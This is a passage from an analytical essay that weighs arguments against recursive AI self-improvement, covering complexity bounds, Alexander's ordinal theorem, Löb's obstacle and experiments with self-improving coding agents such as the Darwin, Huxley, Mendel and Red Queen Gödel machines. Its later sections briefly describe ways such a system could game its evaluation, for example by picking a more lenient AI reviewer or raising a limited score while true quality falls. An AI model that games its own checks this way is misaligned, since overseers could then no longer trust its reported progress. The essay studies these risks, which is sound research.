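4. R could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the first step.

Informally, he writes, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. The programmer Matt Mahoney had made the same point in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. He listed it among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), writing that an agent that could "reliably produce or test" a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

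The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn anything. Suppose a student cannot solve differential equations in September, takes a course, and can solve them by June. By this reasoning, taking the course was part of her process of solving them, so she could already solve them in September. That contradicts the assumption that she could not, so the course cannot have taught her.

The mistake is that "can solve" changes its meaning between the first step and the last. In September the student cannot solve the equations *now*, meaning that she would fail an exam on them. She can still *come to* solve them, meaning that some series of steps open to her ends with her solving them, so there is no contradiction. If the first step instead means that R can never come to solve the problem by any route, the argument is valid, but it shows only that a program that will never solve a problem will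 not solve it by rewriting itself. It gives no reason to think that any particular problem is out of R's reach.

A time limit makes the difference measurable. Suppose the course takes 400 hours and enables the student to solve each equation in ten minutes. In a three-hour exam, she would solve none before the course and 18 after it. Her results would be the same only if the exam were long enough for her to take the course during it. A program that spends a year rewriting itself and then solves each problem in a second has improved in the same sense.

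A defender could credit the builder with whatever its products do. One comment on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues that if one AI builds a second and the second does something, then the first did it too, by building the second. In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". It also doesn't show that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence. If they did create one, they would count as unbounded themselves, so its existence would be consistent with the rule that no builder surpasses itself.

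In his version, Mahoney also claims that an agent could not *test* a more intelligent one. Five days later, Mahoney (2008) considered a possible answer, which is to test it with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. With primes of 1,000 digits each, a parent program could instantly check an answer it had no practical way of finding.

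Mahoney doubted that this was enough, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard only because many have tried and failed, so a child program that succeeds may be just slightly more intelligent than those people. But the argument was supposed to show that a parent cannot recognize *any* improvement, and a child that solves a problem its parent cannot is recognizably better at that task. The harder problem is that factoring is only one skill, while a superintelligence needs many, and most of them cannot be checked quickly.

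The contradiction argument doesn't depend on R being a program, so it applies to people as well as machines, and for both it rules out things that plainly happen. Yampolskiy presents it only as an attempt at a proof, and he ends his survey by acknowledging that a system could improve enough to seem superintelligent to us even if the process eventually stopped. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he reexamined six other objections to an intelligence explosion and judged that they "may not be as strong as initially appears".

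### Algorithmic complexity

Mahoney's list included a more technical argument, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity (or Kolmogorov complexity) of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the tosses follow no pattern and the program has to list them. Programs are strings too, so they also have a complexity.

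Write K(P) for the complexity of a program P. Suppose that P receives no input, uses no random numbers, and prints another program, Q:

1. P is a program that outputs Q, so the shortest program that outputs Q is no longer than P.
2. P may itself have a shorter description. A program could use that description to reconstruct P and then run it to obtain Q.
3. The instructions for reconstructing and running P take up a fixed number of bits, c, whatever P is.
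4. Therefore K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c.

The claim is false without the c. McCabe (2008), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc in which a machine prints a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Its descendants form an infinite series of different machines. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, because there are only finitely many programs of a given length. Somewhere in the series, a machine no more complex than the first must therefore print one that is more complex than the first.

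Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series is O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the logarithm of n. One can reconstruct the nth program from the first program, the number n, and an instruction to keep running each program to get the next. The first program and the instruction have a fixed length, and writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. A billion generations of self-improvement therefore add only about 30 bits of complexity, roughly the amount needed to store four letters of ordinary text.

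The model in which Mahoney proved the bound allows a closed line of machines to improve endlessly, though they could hardly improve at all if complexity measured ability. He gives programs a goal, which is a score for their output, and defines an improving sequence as an infinite series of programs in which each scores higher than the last. He calls a program self-improving if it prints the next program in such a sequence. In September 2008 he announced that he had written one, which he called "rather trivial". Its descendants keep getting better at their goal while their complexity barely changes.

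### Why complexity is not ability

More complex programs are often worse. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and is both shorter and more accurate. Random noise has the highest complexity, and the same commenter points out that several megabytes of false data would make a program more complex without improving its predictions.

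Programs of equal complexity can also differ enormously in ability, because the measure ignores running time. Another commenter compares AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, after one practice game and after 10²⁰. The two versions are nearly equal in complexity, since their code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, but only the second is any good at Go now. McCabe similarly argues that a billion personal computers can do far more work than one but are not much more complex, since a short instruction to repeat the description of one covers them all.

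Yudkowsky gives an extreme example: a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, spreads across galaxies, and builds superintelligences that exchange everything they learn. By definition, the complexity of this civilization is at most 400 bits. A human programmer who wrote the simulation would be far more complex, because specifying one particular brain takes many more bits, but would obviously be less capable than the civilization.

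Complexity does limit one kind of ability. No program solves the halting problem for all programs, but one could solve it for every program of up to N bits, and it would need a complexity of about N bits itself. Yudkowsky argues that this does not show that a mind has to take in complexity from outside to become better at mathematics. High complexity is necessary for answering all those questions but not sufficient, and swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would raise a mind's complexity without teaching it any mathematics. Turing machines also fall far short of this limit. He says he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 states, or rows in its table of rules, solved the halting problem for all machines with 50.

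### Open systems

The complexity bound applies only to a closed system. When a program receives input, the complexity of its output can be as high as the program's complexity plus the input's, plus a constant. McCabe adds that any real device receives so much complex input that "the whole issue is moot".

People are not closed systems, because they take in information from the world. Mahoney estimates that human genes contain about 10⁷ bits of information and that a brain can learn about 10⁹ bits, so an adult can hold about a hundred times as much information as their genes. He did not intend his bound to cover human education, machine learning or economic development. In an exchange with a list member called Denis (2008), he explained that he did not count these as recursive self-improvement, because they use information that was not available at the start.

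Machine learning draws on outside information in the same way. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and its successors can learn from new text, from experiments and from whether their code runs. A model that trains only on its own output is much closer to a closed system. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that such a loop does not produce improvement by itself, because copying the previous model's output more faithfully does not make the next model better. But the paper describes its thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, and it distinguishes between being independent of people and being isolated from the world. A machine that read instruments and ran its own experiments would need little human help but would still take in outside information.

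Very little outside information can be enough to correct inherited errors. In a simple mathematical model that Zenil and colleagues use, each system learns partly from its predecessor and partly from the world, and the world's share determines how fast the first system's errors disappear. If the share is 1/2 for the first successor, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1/100 of the original error remains after 99 generations, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error never disappears.

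The argument is partly right. A closed machine cannot work out how a coin tossed out of sight landed, and neither can any successor it builds, nor people in a sealed room. But closed systems can still become faster, find better methods and draw new conclusions from what they already know. If M failed because its owners had cut it off from the world, they could fix this by connecting it.

### Alexander's theorem

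The most interesting of these proofs is by the mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he defined a measure of intelligence and proved that, under certain conditions, a creator always scores higher on it than its creation. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) gives a more accessible version.

The measure uses ordinals, which also came up in Good's objection to Lucas. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), is larger than all of these. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω·2, and the series never ends. Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. He calls a program an *ordinal notation* if everything it prints is also an ordinal notation. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints.

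The definition looks circular, but it has a starting point. A program that prints nothing qualifies automatically, because it has no output that could break the rule, and it stands for 0. The others build on it:

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---:|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | The program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with `End` and adds another `Print` each time | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
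| A program that prints the code of that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| A loop that starts with the program for ω and adds another `Print` each time | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω·2 |

A quine, a program that prints its own code, is not an ordinal notation, because its ordinal would have to be larger than itself. Alexander excludes quines by limiting the set to programs that the rule requires it to contain.

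Getting from 1 to 2 only requires repeating the previous step. Getting to ω requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that covers all of it, and a larger ordinal such as ω² requires a loop that writes loops. Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize, so the ordinals an agent can reach are a reasonable measure of one kind of intelligence.

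He applies the measure to idealized agents that are *truthful*, meaning that everything they know is true. Such an agent also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and a Turing machine could list all its knowledge. The intelligence of an agent X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs that X knows to be ordinal notations. If X recognizes the programs for all the whole numbers and no others, then |X| = ω. If it also recognizes the program for ω, |X| is at least ω + 1.

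Now suppose that a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. The theorem is that |X| > |Y|:

1. Imagine that someone orders Y to spend eternity listing every program it knows to be an ordinal notation.
2. Y is a machine, so some program, P, prints exactly that list. X knows Y's code, so X can write P, for example by pasting Y's code into a simulator. X does not need to run it.
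3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on the list really is an ordinal notation.
4. Any program that prints only ordinal notations is one itself. X therefore knows that P is an ordinal notation.
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all those on Y's list, which is exactly |Y|.
6. |X| is larger than the ordinal of every notation that X knows, including P. So |X| > |Y|.

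For example, if Y knows only the programs for the whole numbers, then |Y| = ω and P stands for ω. X knows that P is an ordinal notation, so |X| is at least ω + 1. In general, X can combine everything Y knows about ordinals into one program that stands for |Y|, so |X| is at least |Y| + 1.

### Why such a line must end

If X creates Y on these terms, Y creates Z, and so on, the measure falls with every generation. A falling series of ordinals always ends. For example, a series of whole numbers that starts at 5 can fall at most five times. A series that starts at an infinite ordinal also ends. If it starts at ω, it must next fall to a whole number, such as a million, and can then fall at most that many more times. A line of lone creators can therefore be as long as one likes, but it cannot go on forever.

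Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law, Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin's view that no organism fertilizes itself for endless generations. Even plants that normally fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, such as when a storm breaks the part of the flower that shields the pollen. Under Alexander's theorem, a line of truthful agents that verify their successors must also either end or occasionally include an agent with more than one creator.

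In 2019 he saw the theorem as a reason to be sceptical of the intelligence explosion, though he claimed only that an explosion is not "a foregone conclusion". If creators always know the code and truthfulness of what they create, then by this measure even the first step of Good's sequence is impossible.

Alexander's own qualifications weaken the conclusion considerably. Y may solve practical problems better than X and work much faster, perhaps so fast that X could never simulate it in practice. The theorem compares them only by the mathematical knowledge each could list given unlimited time. Suppose mathematicians write a program that derives theorems from axioms they trust. If the mathematicians meet his conditions, they rank above the program because they also know that everything it proves is true, even though it might find proofs in an afternoon that would have taken them a century.

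Two creators can also escape the theorem by working together. If X and a second agent each write part of Y and keep their code secret from each other, neither knows all of Y's code. Each can trust Y because it trusts the other agent, but neither can write the program P, so Y may surpass both. However, if a single agent created both of them and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would still rank below that agent.

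Y could also learn after its creation. Alexander answers that Y will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, so one could tell X what they were and then compare the two. But the theorem would then apply to a better-informed X, leaving open whether Y can surpass the X that built it. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns that a certain infinite ordinal exists because it trusts its mathematics professor. If Y meets such a professor and X does not, Y may surpass X.

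### Makers who cannot verify what they make

The proof works for any idealized agent X that knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, even if X did not build Y. X could have found the code on a disk and been assured of Y's truthfulness by somebody it trusts. Creation matters only because Alexander assumes that a lone creator knows the code it wrote and, if it aims to build a highly intelligent machine, will make sure the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods.

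Engineers who train a language model arguably satisfy the condition about code, because they have the program and the weights, and the theorem does not require them to run a simulation. But they do not know that the model is truthful. Language models still assert false things, including in mathematics, so the theorem does not apply to them. It would not apply even to a future model that made no mistakes, unless its makers knew that it made none.

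A small example shows why this matters. Suppose X suspects but cannot establish that a certain program is a notation for a very large ordinal. X builds Y and gives it this claim as an axiom. If the claim is true, Y can be truthful and know of a larger ordinal than any X knows, so |Y| > |X|. X has then built something better than itself by taking a risk. People take a similar risk on a vast scale when they train a model on material that nobody has checked and keep the result if it performs well.

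The theorem gives people no advantage over machines. The proof requires only Y to be mechanical, so an idealized person who verified a machine completely would rank above it, just as an idealized machine would. The method of building does matter, however. If M makes only successors whose code and truthfulness it knows, the theorem explains why it never makes a machine better than itself. Its makers, who work by training and testing, could still make a machine better than M, and so could M if it used their methods.

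Knowing that a builder is truthful is a very strong condition, because an idealized agent that knows its own code cannot know that it is truthful. If it could, the theorem would apply with X and Y as the same agent and give |X| > |X|, which is impossible. Alexander concludes that an agent can print an exact copy of itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 leads to a similar difficulty. A proof system trusts itself about a sentence if it can prove that the sentence is true whenever the system proves it. Löb showed that if a system trusts itself about a sentence, it can already prove that sentence. In outline, for a system S and a sentence A:

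1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence, L, which amounts to "if S proves L, then A".
3. If S proved L, it would also prove that it proves L, and the two together give A. S can follow this reasoning itself, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
4. Combined with the first step, this gives "if S proves L, then A". That is L, so S has now proved L.
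5. S can check this proof, so it also proves "S proves L". Together with L, this gives A.

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved it when Löb was writing. A system that could prove "if this system proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could also prove the conjecture. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore cannot prove that its proof of a sentence would be reliable unless it can already prove the sentence. If it could prove this about every sentence, it would also prove "0 = 1".

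Suppose a machine that acts only on proof is designing a successor that will reason with the same system and make decisions nobody can foresee. The machine cannot approve each decision in advance, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. That means proving its own system sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

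The machine can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose a sequence of systems runs from T₀ to T₁₀₀, and each system after T₀ adds the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. A machine that reasons with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The 100th successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way, because the sequence contains no weaker system. As in Alexander's theorem, a builder that must fully verify its successors can make only builders that know less.

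Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Alexander knew of endless descending chains of theories like these, but noted that they exist only in languages weaker than the one his agents understand. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* tentatively suggests that beliefs that fall short of proof may also avoid it.

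### "Cannot prove it is better" and "cannot build it"

Löb's theorem limits what a builder can prove about a successor, but it does not prevent a machine from writing the code of a better machine and running it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) assumes that the successor is much more intelligent than the agent that builds it, and describes the difficulty as making sure that the successor serves the first agent's goals. Yampolskiy likewise lists Löb's theorem as an obstacle to verifying that a modified program keeps its original goal.

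A missing proof stops only a builder that cannot act without one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a builder, the Gödel machine. It contains a description of its own code, hardware and goal, and it searches for proofs about them. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful, so it will never adopt an improvement if no such proof exists.

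Suppose that M is a Gödel machine and has stopped improving for this reason. Its engineers could write the same change by hand, test it on a few thousand problems and keep it. People would then have built a better machine than M although M could not, and the parity premise would be false. The engineers would only need to be more willing than M to act on incomplete evidence, not more intelligent. They cannot prove their own reasoning sound either, as the debate over Lucas's argument brought out, but people build computers without such a proof.

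*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Löb's theorem and Mahoney's logarithm "bound recursive self-improvement (RSI) without precluding its existence".

### The limits of testing

Tests also have limits, which apply to people too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a *gate*, an automatic procedure that always either accepts or rejects each proposed change to a program. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

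Their proof uses a standard on which a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0 and a proposed replacement runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the replacement, it prints 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects the replacement, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that a randomized gate cannot exist either, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate.

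The theorem requires a gate that classifies every possible candidate correctly, but a builder can work with a much weaker one. For example, a gate could run each candidate for a million steps and accept only those that print 1 in that time. It would never accept a bad program, and it would find many good ones. It would miss any good program that took longer, including the contrary program, which could not finish running the gate on itself within the limit. Missing some improvements would slow the builder down but would not prevent it from making others.

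*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that an agent with limited resources cannot certify from the inside that it or its successor is generally intelligent, because generality covers tasks it has never seen. The agent can still get measurably better at the tasks it has seen. Human testers cannot try every task either, so they have the same problem.

Acting on tests does carry a risk that proof would remove. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be made reliable if it scores only a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but it is then reliable only about that limited score. They construct a sequence of programs in which the limited score rises with every update while the true score falls. A laboratory that relied on such a score could release a series of supposed improvements and end up with a worse machine than it started with, and M could make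 itself worse in the same way.

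## What a plateau in self-improvement shows

No proof shows that a builder cannot build something better than itself, so the inference has to rest on experience. Researchers have built many programs that try to improve themselves, and most made a few gains and then stopped. Whether this is evidence about what people can build depends on why the programs stopped.

### Four causes of a plateau

A program may stop improving because its search is stuck. Suppose it tries only small changes to its own code and keeps only those that raise its score. Eventually it will reach a local optimum, a version that no small change improves, even if a very different version would score far higher.

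A program that stops improving may also have no reliable way to tell better versions from worse ones. If it grades its own answers and makes the same mistakes in grading as in answering, it will throw away improvements and keep errors. A test that has become too easy also hides differences, since two programs that both score 100% look equally good.

Or the machine may lack something it cannot get for itself, such as data, memory or processing power. For a program built around a language model, this includes a better model if the program cannot retrain or replace the one it has.

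The remaining possibility is a true ceiling, where the machine could not build a better one whatever anyone changed. The inference works only if that ceiling also applies to people.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Cause | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck search | The search method, with the same model, tests and budget | Improvement resumes |
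| Unreliable judgement | The source of feedback, for example by adding outside answers or harder tests | Improvement resumes |
| Fixed data or hardware | The supply of data, computing power or underlying models | Improvement resumes |
| True ceiling | All of these, repeatedly | Nothing helps |

A ceiling is the hardest to establish, because somebody may still think of another change to try, and a single success would refute it. The plateau itself also needs to be checked, because if an experiment ended when the money ran out, its last score may only be the point where the researchers stopped.

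### AM, Eurisko and the growth of the search

Lenat's AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics, and its successor Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb. Hall thinks they came closest of the early programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Both plateaued, which he attributes to the limits of search. He says genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, has the same limits.

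Every structure a program builds gives it more ways to build the next one. If it can choose among ten parts at each step, there are 1,000 possible structures with three parts and ten billion with ten. Unless the number of good structures grows as fast, the program has to search longer and longer for each one.

Hall points out that evolution faces this problem too. It searches and builds on what it finds, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that some technique keeps reducing the search as organisms become more complex, and that people could probably adapt it for software. This is a reasonable argument against a universal ceiling, although evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to search with, which no programmer can match.

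People have since gone far beyond these programs. In 2007, Hall called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces progress on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether a system can fix real reported problems in open-source Python projects. GPT-4, with a tool to find relevant files, solved about 1.7% of them. A better interface between model and computer raised the figure to about 12.5%. By late 2024 the best systems solved more than 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, and a year later more than 70%. The change of problem set explains some of the rise, but most of it came from new models and tools, not from running Eurisko for longer.

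### Models that judge their own work

In Self-Refine, a method Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticizes and rewrites it. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, report that the gains stop after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

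A model can get worse by revising its answers even if it is fairly good at fixing mistakes. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and when it revises, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains six and loses eight, leaving 78. If a person or an answer-checking program marks the wrong answers and the model revises only those, it gains the same six and loses none, for a total of 86. The model is no better at fixing mistakes in the second case, but it scores higher because it is told which answers are wrong.

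Poor judgement is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Qu and colleagues in which models often failed to correct errors even after being told where the errors were, so a better grader alone would not be enough for such models.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to rewrite the program that directs the model's work. It gets outside feedback by scoring each version on benchmark tasks. The model does not change, so a better program still has to work with what the model can already do.

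Training a new model on an old model's output can cause *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Each generation learns from the previous one's text, and the text becomes less varied, partly because rare things drop out by chance. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of a model's output, and the next model trains on 100 samples. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model never learns the fact, it cannot pass it on. Later generations can then lose more facts but cannot recover this one without help.

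According to Zhang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny fraction of model-generated text can stop larger training sets from producing better models. This is a serious problem for a closed line of models, even one that understood itself perfectly, because the cause is the data. But people can go back to older records, make new measurements or keep a model's output out of the training set, so a line that collapses does not show that its makers could not train a better model.

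### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent experiments have mostly used *coding agents*. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions and tools. Since the scaffold is code, the agent can edit it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a line of such systems, starting with Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running.

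The best known is the work of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They consider the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires to be impossible in practice, so their system relies on tests instead:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into its scaffold.
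3. The new agent attempts a set of problems.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one. The researchers supplied the language models, the problems and the rule for choosing parents, and kept all three fixed during each run.

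The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made every change, so improvements to the agents never improved the process of making changes, and early gains soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a single bad edit made further progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system with the same models and problems, so their lower scores cannot have been the limit of what those models could achieve. Two agents in the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that required a gain at every step would have abandoned that line.

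The researchers then passed the 50% level without further self-improvement by replacing the agents' model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model solved 59.5% of 200 problems in the best scaffold, compared with 19% in the original one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that the underlying model inherently limits their system, and they suggest letting a future version retrain that model. They leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, so 50% may not have been a plateau.

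### Choosing which agents to develop

The Darwin system relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at producing better coders. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong. They compared the scores that the Darwin system uses to choose agents with the best results of those agents' descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. A mediocre agent may therefore have better descendants than a high-scoring one.

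Their system, named after the biologist Julian Huxley, therefore rates an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solve 20 of 50, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 30 of 50. A scores higher on its own, but A's line has solved 26 of 60 problems and B's has solved 34 of 60, so the system would usually select B to develop further. Its estimates correlated with later results at 0.78 and 0.63.

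Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and a limit of 800 test attempts. The agent began at 40% on 60 SWE-bench problems:

| System | Final score | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 30 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 32 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 34 |

A difference of two problems is too small to show much on its own, although Huxley also came first on Polyglot and needed far less computing time than Darwin on both benchmarks. The run of an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is more revealing. After 360 attempts, it kept producing text too long for its language model to process and made no further progress. Its score stopped rising because of a fault that an engineer could probably have fixed.

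In a larger experiment, Huxley raised an agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems from 53.2% to 61.4%, using GPT-5 mini throughout and leaving its weights unchanged. The resulting agent solved 49% of another set, SWE-bench Lite, with the same model and 57.3% with the larger GPT-5.

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes new tools while it works on each problem, without a long search beforehand. It solved five more problems out of 60 (8.3 percentage points) than the best of three earlier self-improving agents. This sample is also small, but the result suggests that the earlier searches had not found the best scaffold.

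### Learning more from each failure

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed what an agent sees when it edits itself. In the Darwin and Huxley systems, the agent studies one attempt at one problem, usually a failed one. The Mendel system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different problems, or its own and another agent's attempts at the same problem.

Comparing failures makes it easier to find the fault. Suppose a problem depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is broken. An agent that sees only this failure and picks a part at random has a one in five chance of choosing the broken one. If a second failed problem depends on only two of the same parts, including the broken one, an agent that compares the failures can pick from those two, and its chance rises to one in two. It makes fewer repairs to parts that already work, even though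 its skill at repairing them hasn't improved.

Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel systems with the same starting agent, the same language model and the same number of tests and edits. On a subset of 60 Polyglot problems, both systems started at 50.8%. Huxley reached 77.9% and Mendel reached 93.2%. Mendel reached 79.7% without the comparison between problems and 74.6% without the comparison between agents. Huxley's score was limited by its search method rather than by the model, but someone who had seen only the Huxley run might have concluded that the model could do no better than about 78%.

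Luck may account for part of the gap, because it was only three problems on a SWE-bench subset and the researchers could afford few repeated runs. The problems are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Improvement on one benchmark did not always carry over to others. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the agent that Huxley produced on Polyglot scored 13.3%, and Mendel's agent scored 26.7%.

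With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mendel's scaffold solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. Further runs on that benchmark may well plateau simply because so few problems are left to solve.

### Changing the judge

The clearest plateau in these experiments appears in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which compared two systems on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The baseline, a version of the Huxley system, judged agents only by fixed tests. The other system also used an AI code reviewer, which improved along with the agents.

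Letting a system change its own reviewer is risky, because the easiest way to score higher is to choose a more lenient one. To limit this risk, the Red Queen system divides the search into periods and keeps one reviewer fixed during each. At the end of a period, a new reviewer takes over only if it predicts more accurately than the old one whether code changes in a separate set were accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that agents do not benefit from its mistakes.

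The two systems reached similar levels at the same search cost. The baseline then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving. On problems that neither had seen during the search, the baseline's best agent solved 75% and the Red Queen's solved 82.1%. Both systems used the same model, so 75% was not the model's limit. However, the extra signal came partly from outside the system, because the reviewers were checked against known verdicts.

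Paying for more computation was an even simpler way to get past 75%. GPT-6 Astra in a basic scaffold solved 76.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 83% at its high one. The baseline's own agent, which had stopped improving at low effort, reached 82.1% at the high setting.

The evidence is weaker for tasks without a definite answer. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the baseline. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, and no human judged the papers. The baseline's reviewer also accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so such a judge can reward the wrong thing. On mathematical proofs, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and the baseline 3.73, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4. A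 hand-designed system scored 4.07.

In these experiments, people made most of the changes that took agents past an earlier level. They installed newer models, designed better searches, supplied known verdicts and paid for more reasoning. We would expect this if the systems were limited by their circumstances rather than by a ceiling that also applies to their makers. It also means the experiments do not show a machine improving without limit on its own.

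### Benthall's limits

In Benthall (2015), *Don't Fear the Reaper*, there is a more general argument that self-modification soon runs into limits. It starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance. If a system's effort to improve itself rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may grow too. For example, if effort is 2I and recalcitrance is 10 + I, where I is the system's intelligence, the rate is 1 when I is 10 and 1.8 when I is 90. The rate approaches 2 but never reaches it, so intelligence keeps growing without limit, but almost linearly rather than exponentially.

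To see whether recalcitrance does grow, Benthall considers prediction, which he takes to be part of any improvement in intelligence. His ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates these probabilities as data come in. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the update more exactly, but no more exactly than perfectly.
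- **Speed.** It can find faster methods, but its hardware sets a limit.
- **The prior.** It cannot improve this intelligently without data, because the prior is by definition what it assumes before learning anything.
- **Data.** It can make better predictions from better data, but it has to get them from the world.

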